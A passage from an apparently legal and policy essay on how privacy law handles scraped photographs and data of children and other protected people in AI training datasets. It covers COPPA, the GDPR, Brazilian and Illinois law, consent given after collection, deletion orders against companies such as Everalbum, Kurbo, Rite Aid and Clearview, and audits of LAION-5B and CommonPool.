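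The 2025 amendment therefore has the side effect of making it more attractive to scrape children's pictures than it was before, relative to buying them from an app. An AI company that buys the pictures depends on the app to ask every parent for consent, whereas one that copies them from a public page probably does not have to ask anyone. Neither version of the Rule protects teenagers, because both cover only children under 13.

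### Collecting a child's data to find out that she is a child

The Rule also creates a circular problem for websites that want to know which visitors are children. Websites traditionally ask for a date of birth, but children can lie. Better methods may estimate age from a picture of the visitor's face. But if the visitor is ten, the website has collected a child's photograph without her parent's consent.

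When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the COPPA Rule in 2025, an industry group or company asked for an exception for such photographs, and the agency replied that it had not meant to propose one. The FTC changed course in February 2026, promising in a policy statement, *COPPA*, not to take enforcement action under the Rule against certain websites that collect personal information without prior parental consent to determine a user's age. The promise covers general websites and children's websites whose main audience is not children. Sites aimed mainly at children must still treat every visitor as a child.

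To keep the protection, a website must meet six conditions. It must use the information only to determine age, delete it promptly afterwards, and share it only with third parties that it has reason to trust and that promise in writing to do the same. It must also describe the practice in its privacy policy, keep the information secure, and choose a method that is likely to be reasonably accurate. A company that kept the face pictures to train a model would break the conditions and lose the protection.

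The FTC's promise is weaker than an exception because the agency can withdraw it, and the agency also plans to review the Rule itself. Nor does the promise bind the states, which can also enforce COPPA. It could still help some children indirectly. If an age check shows that a user is eleven, the website has actual knowledge of her age and needs a parent's consent before it lets her post publicly, so fewer of her pictures might be available to scrape. Age checks will not help the two boys in Perth, whose pictures were taken from a website they had never visited.

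### Children's interests in Europe and Brazil

The GDPR also has a narrow rule on parental consent. Article 8 applies only when an organisation offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent as its legal basis. A parent must then give or authorise consent for a child under 16, although each country may lower that age to as low as 13. A developer that scrapes a school's website offers the pupils no service and relies on legitimate interest, so Article 8 does not apply.

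The GDPR also does not treat children's data as a special category. The girl at the swimming carnival is protected by the weight that a developer must give her interests in the balancing test, and the EDPB draft on scraping gives some idea of that weight. According to the draft, data about minors make the processing more intrusive, and being a minor also affects what a person can reasonably expect. The draft sets no age below which the balance always favours the child, and a developer usually does not know which records are children's.

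The EDPB's advice is more practical. It suggests leaving out websites that predictably contain data about vulnerable people, such as sites and social networks that mainly minors use. But a developer that excluded only sites used mainly by minors would miss most of the photographs that Human Rights Watch found, which were in places such as family blogs, whose users are adults. Following the broader principle is harder. Software could recognise many preschools from their web addresses, but a family blog is hard to tell from other blogs without reading it.

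Article 14 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law requires anyone who processes the data of children or adolescents to act in their best interest. For children under 12, it also calls for specific consent from a parent. In 2023 the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) interpreted the article to allow other legal bases, provided that the child's best interest prevails. A scraper relying on another legal basis therefore does not need parental consent in Brazil, but it must still meet the best-interest test, even if someone else posted the picture.

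On 2 July 2024 the authority used the law to order Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to suspend a new privacy policy that let it train AI on data from its platforms. Meta faced a daily fine of 50,000 reais if it did not comply. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, records the preliminary finding that the policy let Meta collect photographs, videos and posts of children and adolescents, contrary to the law's best-interest requirement. Fortune (2024) reported that the authority also objected to the "excessive and unjustified obstacles" faced by people who wanted to opt out.

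Unusually, the order covered people who do not use Meta's platforms, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024). *AI and Personal Data*, a summary by the law firm Azevedo Sette, explains that the order did so because Meta had described its use of personal data only vaguely, which left a particularly large information gap for non-users, who appear in other people's posts.

According to Campos Thomaz, Meta had to send the authority a corrected privacy policy and a declaration that it had suspended the processing, signed by its data protection officer, a member of its executive body or a legal representative. A false declaration would presumably have serious consequences for whoever signed it. But the list of requirements includes no inspection of the training data, so the authority had to rely on Meta's own statement that it had stopped.

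The authority rejected Meta's request to reconsider. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, the case then moved to an action plan, and the authority lifted the ban on 30 August. Digital Policy Alert reports that under the plan, Meta would notify Facebook and Instagram users, explain the training more precisely, and tell them about their right to object. Meta also committed to excluding under-18s' accounts from the training while the authority continued its inquiry.

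In December the authority banned X, formerly Twitter, from training AI on the data of its child users in Brazil and from sharing children's data with others for that purpose, according to Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI* (2024).

These are the strongest measures any regulator described here has taken over children's data in AI training, but those still in force depend heavily on accounts. Leaving out minors' accounts protects a fifteen-year-old who posts selfies but not a two-year-old in a picture that her grandmother posted, and people without accounts are not notified of their right to object. Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Prevents Meta from Using People to Power Its AI* (2024) presented the July ban as following its report on the Brazilian photographs in LAION-5B. An order to Meta could not have removed those photographs, which LAION had collected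 from other sites. Article 14 may well apply to LAION too, but a regulator in Brasília has much more leverage over Meta, which has millions of Brazilian users, than over a nonprofit in Germany.

### Health, religion and the public web

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing special categories of data, which include data revealing someone's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. Scraped pages often contain such data. A photograph of a first communion reveals a child's religion, and a fundraising page may describe a child's illness. A developer using this data needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) as well as a legal basis under Article 6, so legitimate interest alone is not enough.

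One exception is explicit consent, which a scraper cannot get. Another looks far more promising to developers because it covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which they can argue includes anything on an open web page.

The exception for data that people have made public themselves covers some scraped data. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the person had intended, explicitly and through a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. A man who writes about his depression on an open blog under his own name has done that. A patient whose clinic accidentally published her records has not, and neither has a boy whose mother blogs about his epilepsy. His mother can make many decisions for him, but the exception refers to what the data subject has made public, and it is unclear whether a parent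 can do this for a child. As with the EDPB's approved example of legitimate interest, anyone who scrapes a post without knowing who posted it cannot tell whether the post qualifies.

Another holding in the same judgment threatens scraping much more. The court held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Any large scrape of the web surely includes such an item. Taken literally, this would make most general-purpose scraping in the EU unlawful, so developers need a reason for the prohibition to apply to them less strictly.

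### The search engine analogy

*GC and Others* (2019) concerned four people who wanted Google to remove links that came up when someone searched for their names. One link led to an article about the suicide of a member of the Church of Scientology, which named one of the four as the Church's public relations officer, a job he had since left. The article revealed his religious beliefs, so Google was arguably breaking the EU prohibition on processing such data merely by listing it.

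The Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to search engines, but only within the framework of their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine does not write the pages it lists and cannot vet them all beforehand. The prohibition therefore covers its listing of a page in the results for someone's name, and the search engine applies it by checking that listing when the person asks.

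In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied this reasoning to AI training. The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sought an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because it had told users and given them a way to object. In its view, users who wrote about their own health or religion in public posts had manifestly made that information public. If they wrote about someone else's, the court thought the prohibition applied only once that person made a request. The court examined these questions only summarily because the proceedings were urgent, and its decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

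In its 2026 draft, the EDPB also accepts that *GC and Others* can be relevant to scraping, under four conditions. The processing must have relevant similarities to what a search engine does. The developer must collect special categories of data only incidentally, as an unintended residue. It must be difficult or impossible for the developer to tell whether and to what extent the data include them, and so to keep them out. The developer must also take measures within its powers and capabilities to prevent their spread. It must be able to demonstrate that it meets all four conditions.

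A developer that deliberately scraped a patients' forum would fail, since it could hardly call the medical information there incidental. For a general scrape of the web, the weakest point is the similarity to a search engine, which the EDPB leaves developers to establish case by case. Both search engines and scrapers automatically visit enormous numbers of pages without knowing what is on them. But a search engine links to someone else's page and can remove the link the same day. A developer copies the page and uses it to adjust a model's weights, and the EDPB observes that personal data cannot easily be deleted from a trained model. The Court of Justice could relax the prohibition for Google with little harm to the applicants because removing a link late still worked, whereas a late request to a model developer achieves less.

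### Can people use a right they do not know they need?

Another objection to this approach is that people cannot ask a company to delete data they do not know it has. The applicants in *GC and Others* could discover the injury by typing their own names into Google, because the injury was the results page itself. People get no such notice when their data is in a training set. The person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B could do so only because LAION had published its table.

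This is a strong objection to the Cologne court's position on third parties. A woman without a Facebook account might have a cousin who mentions her miscarriage in a public post. Meta notifies its users, so she may never hear of the training, and she might not know about the post either. On the court's reading, the prohibition is meant to protect her, but nothing will trigger it. In the court's defence, Meta did not know about her either, and a company cannot obey a prohibition that depends on facts it cannot discover, but that is equally a reason not to collect the post.

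The EDPB's version is less vulnerable because most of its duties apply without a request. Before collection, the developer must filter out special categories of data, in addition to taking the minimisation steps required for any personal data. Immediately after collection, or as soon as it identifies them, it must delete any such data that the filters missed. It must test the model's resistance to attacks that extract such data and filter the model's output. During use, it must monitor that output and step in when special categories appear. A request is just one way for the developer to learn of a record it should delete, and the person making the request need only give a plausible indication that the record falls under Article 9.

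These duties would help the woman with the cousin. A filter might remove the post because it mentions a miscarriage, even if she and Meta never learned of each other. But she would have no assurance that it had, because the EDPB asks only for good measures, and even those miss some posts. If the filter missed hers, she would have only the right the Cologne court left her, which depends on her finding out. The objection therefore defeats a prohibition that applies only on request, while a prohibition backed by filters protects most people but gives no particular person a way to check whether it protected them.

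The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special categories of data, and to remove any they identified in their datasets or models. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could instead prevent the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties. The Council's position also includes an exception for special categories.

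Under such an exception, developers would not have to resemble a search engine, and much of what the Commission asked for is close to what the EDPB already expects. The word "identifies" weakens the exception because it again rewards developers for not looking for sensitive records. How well the exception works will depend on how firmly regulators insist on the duty to avoid collecting those records in the first place.

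### Faces in Illinois

Article 9 of the GDPR treats biometric data as special category data when an organisation processes them to identify someone uniquely, as a face recognition system does, so a photograph of a face does not automatically qualify. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, makes a similar distinction but has a much less flexible consent rule.

In Illinois, a private organisation may not obtain someone's biometric identifier until it has told the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and has received a written release. A legally authorised representative can sign for a child. Biometric identifiers include fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, but the definition expressly excludes photographs. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the Illinois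 Supreme Court let a mother sue over a theme park's scan of her 14-year-old son's thumb without showing that it had done him any further harm.

The act can reach scrapers because it does not require the organisation to have any relationship with the person. The best-known defendant is Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from scraped photographs. Two Illinois residents also sued IBM over Diversity in Faces, a dataset for AI research released in 2019. It combined about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr with measurements of the faces in them, to help developers make face recognition less biased. A federal judge let the case proceed. The same residents sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset, but those companies won in 2022 because their downloading had not taken place primarily in Illinois.

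A developer of an image generator has an easier defence than IBM because it trains on photographs and captions and ordinarily has no reason to measure anyone's face. The act would therefore give the boys in front of the mural little protection, even if they moved to Chicago, unless someone ran their picture through face recognition software.

*Zellmer v. Meta*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2024, concerns people whom a company cannot identify. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's software turned each face in a new photograph into a string of numbers, called a face signature, and compared it with those of users who had switched on tagging suggestions. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from every stranger in its users' photographs. The appeals court disagreed, holding that Illinois's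 Biometric Information Privacy Act protects non-users too. Zellmer still lost because, on the evidence, a face signature could not identify anyone and so was not a biometric identifier.

The Illinois act applies even when people are hard to reach, but not when they truly cannot be identified. This creates a problem for the family of the girl in the uncaptioned swimming photograph. If they sent a curator another picture of her and asked it to find matches, the curator would have to scan every face in its dataset in a way that can identify people. It could get a written release from her parents for her face, but not from the strangers whose faces it also scanned.

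## Can consent be obtained after the data has been taken?

The consent rules for children, sensitive data and faces assume that somebody asks first, but a scraper has usually taken the data before anyone thinks to ask. Suppose that in 2024, before removing the photograph of the two sisters, LAION had called their family in Santa Catarina and the parents had said they did not mind. By then the picture had been in a public table for two years, and developers had trained image generators on parts of that table.

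Under the GDPR, the parents' answer could not have made the scraping consensual. Article 6 allows processing where a person "has given" consent, and European regulators have long read this as requiring consent before the processing starts. Withdrawal is not retroactive either. If someone withdraws her consent, the organisation must stop processing her data on that basis, but what it did before then remains lawful. An organisation must also choose its legal basis in advance, so it cannot ask for consent and, if that fails, claim a legitimate interest instead. A developer that emails the 5,000 members of a closed group to ask their permission must therefore accept any refusal.

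The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a similar rule by holding companies to their privacy promises. Gateway Learning, the seller of "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, had promised not to rent out its customers' details without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting them to marketers anyway, along with the age ranges and gender of customers' children. In June it rewrote its privacy policy to allow this, and kept renting out what it had collected under the old policy. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to the old data was an unfair practice. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, then head of its consumer protection bureau. The final order (FTC, 2004) barred Gateway from disclosing anything it had collected on its website before 20 June 2003, the day it posted the new policy, unless the customers opted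 in.

Twenty years later, Federal Trade Commission staff warned that a company may break the law if it quietly rewrites its terms to allow AI training on data it already holds. That helps people to whom a company has promised something, but it doesn't help the girl at the swimming carnival, because LAION never promised her anything.

### What a late yes can change

Copying a photograph, storing it, training on it and running the finished model are separate steps, so consent that comes too late for one may still be in time for a later one. In Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB (2024) suggests that developers leave a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can exercise their rights. A developer could also use this period to ask the people it can reach for consent. Their consent would come before the training but after the scraping, which would still need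 another legal basis. Once the model exists, people can consent only to continued storage and future use.

Late permission arguably deserves some weight. The parents in Santa Catarina are the people LAION wronged, if it wronged anyone, and they are entitled to let the matter go. If they understand what LAION did and are content with it, deleting the picture on their behalf ignores the only opinion that should count until the girls are old enough to have their own. Curators also have to hold a record before anyone can ask about it. Nobody could phone the preschool in Perth without first reading the caption, so a rule that gave late permission no effect would encourage curators to delete records unread, leaving families without a say.

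All this supports letting people authorise what happens to the data next, but it does not show that they consented to the taking. If a neighbour borrows your car without asking and you later tell him it was fine, you have dropped your complaint and he may keep using the car, but he still took it without knowing what you would say. Consent protects people because refusing would prevent the act. By the time of LAION's imaginary call, refusing could only have limited the consequences, by removing a row from a table that other people had already downloaded. Some parents would probably say yes simply because refusing no longer seemed worth the trouble.

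If later consent made the original taking acceptable, a company would also have little to lose by taking data first. It could point to the people who agreed, delete the records of those who refused, and keep using the data of everyone who never answered, which in a scrape of the whole web would be nearly everyone.

### Two practices where later agreement counts

Medicine and contract law both give effect to agreement that comes late, so a defender of after-the-fact consent might look to them for support.

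Article 35 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation lets doctors enrol a patient in an emergency trial before asking for her consent, a practice known as deferred consent. For example, they might give an unconscious patient in cardiac arrest a new drug that works only if given within minutes. They can do this only if there is no time to ask her or her legal representative, there are scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit for her, they know of no earlier objection from her, and the trial poses minimal risk compared with the standard treatment. They must then seek consent without undue delay. If she refuses, they must tell her that she can object to the use of the data they have gathered so far.

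In some emergency trials, doctors give an unconscious patient a trial drug and ask for her consent when she wakes up, which is called deferred consent. Her consent determines whether she stays in the trial, but it does not justify giving her the drug. If it did, the doctors would have wronged every patient who woke up and refused. The treatment is justified by the emergency and the conditions the doctors met at the time, including an ethics committee's approval of the trial. Scraping involves no such emergency, since a picture of a child's birthday party will still be there next month, and the child does not stand to benefit. Some patients die before anyone can ask them, and researchers have to decide separately, with their ethics committees, what happens to those patients' data. These patients are the closest medical parallel to the unidentifiable people in LAION-5B, because deferred consent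 cannot be obtained from either group.

Contract law is more promising because the later agreement applies retroactively. In the United States, England and other common-law countries, a minor can usually get out of a contract. If a seventeen-year-old buys a car in instalments, she can return it and stop paying. But if she turns eighteen and confirms the deal, or just keeps the car and goes on paying, she has ratified the contract and it binds her as if she had been an adult from the start.

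Many children in scraped photographs are now adults, but ratification suits their case less well than that of someone who bought a car as a minor. The car buyer is confirming an agreement she made herself, with a dealer she has met, on terms she can read, whereas the children made no agreement with LAION. If the buyer keeps driving the car without objecting, that suggests she accepts the purchase, but we can't infer anything from the silence of a teenager who has never heard of LAION-5B.

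Similarly, under the GDPR, a parent's valid consent for a child remains valid when the child reaches the age of digital consent, until the child withdraws it. The organisation must tell the child that they can do so. Silence can therefore prolong existing consent but not create it. In all these cases the person to ask is known, because the patient is in a hospital bed, the dealer has the buyer's signature, and the online service has the child's account.

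### Why an opt-out is something else

Developers that cannot ask people for consent often let them object instead. People who don't object have not given consent after the fact, because the GDPR requires a statement or a clear affirmative act, and silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. An opt-out procedure records only objections, so it cannot distinguish someone who has never heard of the dataset from someone who looked herself up in it and decided she doesn't care.

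It also requires a lot of effort from people who object. For example, the parents of the girl in the uncaptioned swimming photograph could not have found her by typing her name into LAION's search tool.

Spawning, a company founded by artists and technologists, built a similar search site called Have I Been Trained, where people can add images or a whole website to a "Do Not Train" registry. Stability AI agreed to honour the registry when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. In March 2023, Spawning announced that the registry had received 80 million opt-outs, a little over one percent of the entries in LAION-5B. Most came through agreements with platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock, and comparatively few came from people searching for their own pictures. The figure therefore mainly reflects intermediaries objecting in bulk for their members, and is a poor guide to how many individuals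 would object if they knew. The registry also serves mainly people who own images or run websites. The girl at the swimming carnival could not register her school's site herself, though the school could do so and protect her.

In 2023 Meta offered a form for people who objected to its use of information about them from other sources. Artists who filled it in told *Wired* that Meta said it could not process their requests without evidence that their personal information appeared in its AI's responses. To object, they first had to get the model to produce personal information about them.

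The opt-out list that the EDPB suggests for scrapers is better, since people can join it before collection begins. They name the websites they don't want the developer to scrape and provide information that identifies them there. This would work for someone who posts under her own name on two forums, but she would have to give her name and the names of the forums to every AI developer that keeps such a list. The list would not protect a four-year-old whose preschool posted his picture, unless his parents knew about the page.

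### Deleting the data and the model

When a company has used data without the required consent, American authorities have sometimes let it seek that consent afterward and sometimes made it destroy what it built with the data.

The best example is Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the company switched on face recognition by default for all its mobile users except those in three US states and the EU, and kept the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under the settlement, as described by the law firm Skadden (2021), Everalbum had to delete the photographs and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and all data taken from other users who did not expressly consent within 90 days. It also had to delete any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information.

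So Everalbum could keep the data of users who agreed in time, but it had to delete its models however many users agreed. That seems right, because records can be sorted by whether each person agreed, but a model mixes them all, and an app is unlikely to get every user's consent. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model retains what it learned from the data, so deleting only the data leaves the company with most of what it gained. The FTC had laid the groundwork for this remedy in its case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data.

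In a 2022 case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, the app's owner, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the children's data. Lawyers call this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", which means making a company give up models it built with data it should not have used. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes the order as the first of its kind under COPPA, the children's privacy law. According to the Justice Department, the company could use information it had already collected only if it obtained verifiable parental consent. Similarly, under a 2025 settlement over children's location data, Apitor must delete its Android users' information unless it notifies their parents and gets their consent, the law firm Perkins Coie reports.

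Everalbum, Kurbo and Apitor had users they could contact. The case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to scraping, because it ran face recognition on shoppers who had mostly never given it their names. In 2023 the FTC ordered Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and banned it from using face recognition for security for five years. No shopper had to come forward. Deletion can protect people who cannot be asked for consent, because a company can delete everything without knowing whose data it holds.

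The most recent case ended without such an order. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photographs to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that this broke OkCupid's privacy policy and that OkCupid and its owner, Match, then took steps to conceal it. The March 2026 settlement bars both companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices. It carries no fine because the agency cannot impose one for a first violation of this kind. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that Clarifai did not pay for the data or sign any agreement about how it could use them.

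Clarifai had asked for the photographs, but the authorities did not accuse it of anything. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai certified to the agency in April, twelve years after receiving the photographs, that it had deleted them. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models it had trained on them. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and its own statement is the only public evidence that they are gone.

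Other companies may now face milder terms too. On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletion orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

### Clearview AI

Authorities have pursued Clearview AI, a face search company, harder than any other scraper. It has copied billions of photographs from the open web without asking anyone for consent. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get back others of the same person, with links to the pages they came from.

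In 2020, while facing lawsuits under the Illinois biometrics law, Clearview told a court that it had found a way to exclude the state's residents. It had blocked searches of photographs whose embedded data placed them in Illinois. It would also stop analysing faces in pictures with such data, on servers with Illinois internet addresses, or on websites with words like "Chicago" in their address. These signs show where a picture was taken or stored, but the law protects people, wherever they are photographed. The database would therefore still include a Chicago resident photographed on holiday in Florida, and would leave out a tourist photographed in Chicago. Many social networks also strip the location from pictures when people upload them. Everalbum could exclude whole states far more easily because it could go by where its own users lived.

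Two years later, Clearview responded differently when France fined it 20 million euros and ordered it to delete the data of people in France. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said deletion was impossible because nobody could tell from a public photograph whether a person was a French citizen. The order covered people in France whatever their nationality, though it can also be hard to tell from a photograph whether someone is in France. Even so, the company could delete every picture that might show someone there.

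Italy and Greece also fined Clearview 20 million euros each in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million in 2024. France added 5.2 million when Clearview did not show that it had complied. Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, saying that Clearview had ignored the EU fines. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a fine of 7.5 million pounds in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British data protection law did cover Clearview's processing and sent the case back.

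American plaintiffs have won more from Clearview. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, the company agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses across the country, and to Illinois police for five years. Illinois residents can block their faces from its search results, but only by uploading a photograph for Clearview to match. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate class settlement, although the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected, partly because it did not make Clearview change its conduct. Clearview could not afford to pay damages, so the class received a claim to 23 percent of the company, then worth an estimated $51.75 million. Members who claimed a share therefore benefit if Clearview does well. Members had to file a claim to get a share, so those who did not know that Clearview had their faces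 got nothing.

### Models trained unlawfully in the EU

If a European regulator finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, it can do more than impose a fine. Under Opinion 28/2024, it can suspend the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining would be enough, how serious the infringement was, and what the remedy would cost. It can act without a complaint, so people do not first have to discover that they are in the data. Some national laws go further. In Italy, for example, nobody may use data processed in breach of data protection rules.

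The EDPB considers the case of a developer that trains a model unlawfully, leaves personal data in it, and then operates it. If a regulator orders the developer to delete those data, the developer can no longer use them in the model. Without such an order, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for the later use, the unlawful training counts against the developer in the balancing test, because people are less likely to have expected a use that began with unlawful scraping.

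Companies often run models that another company developed. A design studio that licenses an image generator has to make an appropriate check that the developer did not build it by processing personal data unlawfully. The EDPB expects the studio to look at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, and to check more thoroughly if the model poses greater risks to the people in the data. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law, and a regulator may take this declaration into account but need not accept it. For most models, no regulator has made a finding either way, and a small studio cannot audit billions of image links. In practice, its check may amount to reading the developer's documentation and searching the news.

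A developer can also anonymise the model before anyone uses it. If it can demonstrate that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not make running it unlawful. The GDPR still covers any personal data users enter later, and a regulator can still punish the original scraping. The parents in Santa Catarina could therefore refuse permission, correctly argue that LAION or a developer had no right to use the picture, and still have no claim under the GDPR against the company running the model. The EDPB warns that a developer cannot merely assert that its model is anonymous, and that regulators should examine the claim in each case.

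## Can children and other protected people be found inside a dataset?

Most of the rules and remedies described so far work only if someone can find the right records. A developer cannot delete children's photographs, or give the children's interests extra weight, without knowing which photographs show children. The developer has a picture, a web address and perhaps a caption for each of several billion entries. Software can search all of these, but each kind of search misses different people.

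The most informative public test is Hong and colleagues' audit of DataComp CommonPool, a table of 12.8 billion image links and captions that other researchers released in 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B. Nobody could check every entry, so in April 2025 the auditors downloaded a random 12.8 million, or 0.1 percent, ran search tools over them, and inspected much of the output by eye. Because the sample was random, they could multiply their counts by a thousand to estimate the totals, with a margin of error. They describe these totals as lower bounds because their tools miss things. More than a fifth of the links in the sample no longer led to a picture, but their captions were still in the table.

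### Addresses and words

The easiest method is to compare each web address with a list of sites that children use. Hong and colleagues tried two lists. The first was the "Safe for Kids" category from the internet company Cloudflare. It matched about 500 sites and 13,000 entries, but these mostly showed toys and cartoons, and a third of the entries came from a forum for people who fly and drive radio-controlled models. The second list covered 52 sites that had joined certification programmes for complying with COPPA. It matched 315 entries, 14 of which showed a child's face.

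Websites made for children evidently publish few pictures of children. The auditors found more revealing records by searching captions for words such as "child". One picture showed a child's passport. Another showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. Such records often came from news articles and blogs, which a list of children's sites would leave out.

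Software can also search text for patterns. Hong and colleagues used Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for strings with a recognisable format, such as credit card numbers, and for words that are probably names. They ran it on the captions and on text that other software had extracted from the pictures. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million pictures. Many of its results were wrong. It mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers, and the auditors had to discard names such as Peter Pan. They checked results by hand and confirmed genuine credit cards, passports and social security numbers. They also found 142 entries that gave someone's full name along with their religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

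The auditors did much of their search for résumés by hand. Keywords such as "curriculum vitae" turned up 3,770 entries, and 3,634 of the pictures could still be downloaded. After the auditors removed everything that was illegible, fake or not a résumé, 805 were left. They then searched for the people online and counted only résumés that shared at least three details, such as a job title and a graduation year, with a LinkedIn profile, news story or similar page. This left 168, which implies that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people with a public online presence. The true number of résumés is probably higher, because some real people have no public profile and the keywords do not catch every résumé. A few of the 168 also gave other people's details, such as the birth dates of the job seeker's children.

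A text search would probably find the two boys in Perth, since the caption gives their full names. It can't find the girl in the swimming photograph, which has no caption. It also misses text that identifies someone without following a pattern, and Hong and colleagues searched mainly in English. Data embedded in picture files is easier to deal with, because a curator can strip it from every file without working out whom it concerns. In the auditors' sample of pictures with location tags, 28.6 percent of the tags gave precise coordinates, and about 6 percent of those pictures also carried a full name.

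### Faces

If the text doesn't help, software has to examine the picture. To protect people's privacy, CommonPool's curators ran a face detector called SCRFD over every picture and stored the position of each face it found. The program that downloads the dataset blurs those areas unless the user turns blurring off.

In the curators' comparison of face detectors, SCRFD found 90.5 percent of the real faces (its recall), and 75.9 percent of its detections were real faces (its precision). Rekognition, a commercial system from Amazon, did better on both, with 93.8 percent recall and 86.1 percent precision. Hong and colleagues suggest that the curators may have chosen SCRFD because it was efficient and free.

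A face detector with 90 percent recall still misses a large number of faces in a dataset of billions of pictures. The auditors ran Rekognition on 100,000 random entries and found 1,445 pictures in which it reported a face and SCRFD reported none. They looked at all 1,445 and found human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face in 234. Scaling the 854 pictures up to the full dataset gives an estimate of at least 100 million missed faces, with an upper end of 119 million. That range leaves out faces that both systems missed, as well as pictures in which SCRFD detected one face but not the others.

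Most of these faces are tiny, at less than 400 pixels, so a stranger would have trouble recognising them. Many are sharp, however, and the tool also missed people at greater risk. Of the 142 entries that linked a name to a sensitive trait, 139 showed a face, and the tool would have left 20 of those unblurred. The missed faces were also darker than the ones it caught and, according to Rekognition's unreliable age estimates, younger. If those estimates are right, the tool protects children less well than adults.

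The auditors judged that 48 of the 854 pictures unambiguously showed a child under 13. Scaled up in the same way, that is about six million pictures of young children with unblurred faces in CommonPool, though the estimate is rough because it depends on only 48 pictures. Lists of children's sites find few of these pictures. At the same rate, the auditors' sample of 12.8 million entries would contain about 6,000, but the list of COPPA-certified sites led them to 14 children's faces.

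### Who looks under 18?

A face detector can't tell a child from an adult, so a curator looking for children also needs software that estimates age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software on government photographs of people of known age. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report that NIST keeps updating, uses photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices.

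Facial age estimation software does well with small children. On visa photographs from Mexico, the most accurate algorithm had an average error of about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds. The software does much worse near 18, the usual legal threshold. In the August 2025 update, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 in immigration-office portraits ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives 3.08 years as the mean error in NIST's record. With errors of this size, the software cannot reliably separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

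Shops that sell alcohol have a similar problem, so many ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. NIST tests age-estimation algorithms under the same rule, called Challenge 25, by counting how many minors they place at 25 or older. In the August 2025 update, the best algorithm made this error with about 2 percent of 17-year-olds and the worst with more than half. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the lowest Challenge 25 error rate in the May 2026 results was 1.7 percent, give or take one point.

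These averages combine groups with very different error rates. One of the most accurate algorithms in the August 2025 update, from the company Regula, placed about 7 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa at 25 or older, compared with 1.3 percent of girls and 0.2 percent of boys born in East Asia. A curator that relied on it would fail some groups of children much more often than others, and switching to another algorithm might only change which groups it fails most. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, points out that the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the people in the pictures, the image resolution and the age threshold.

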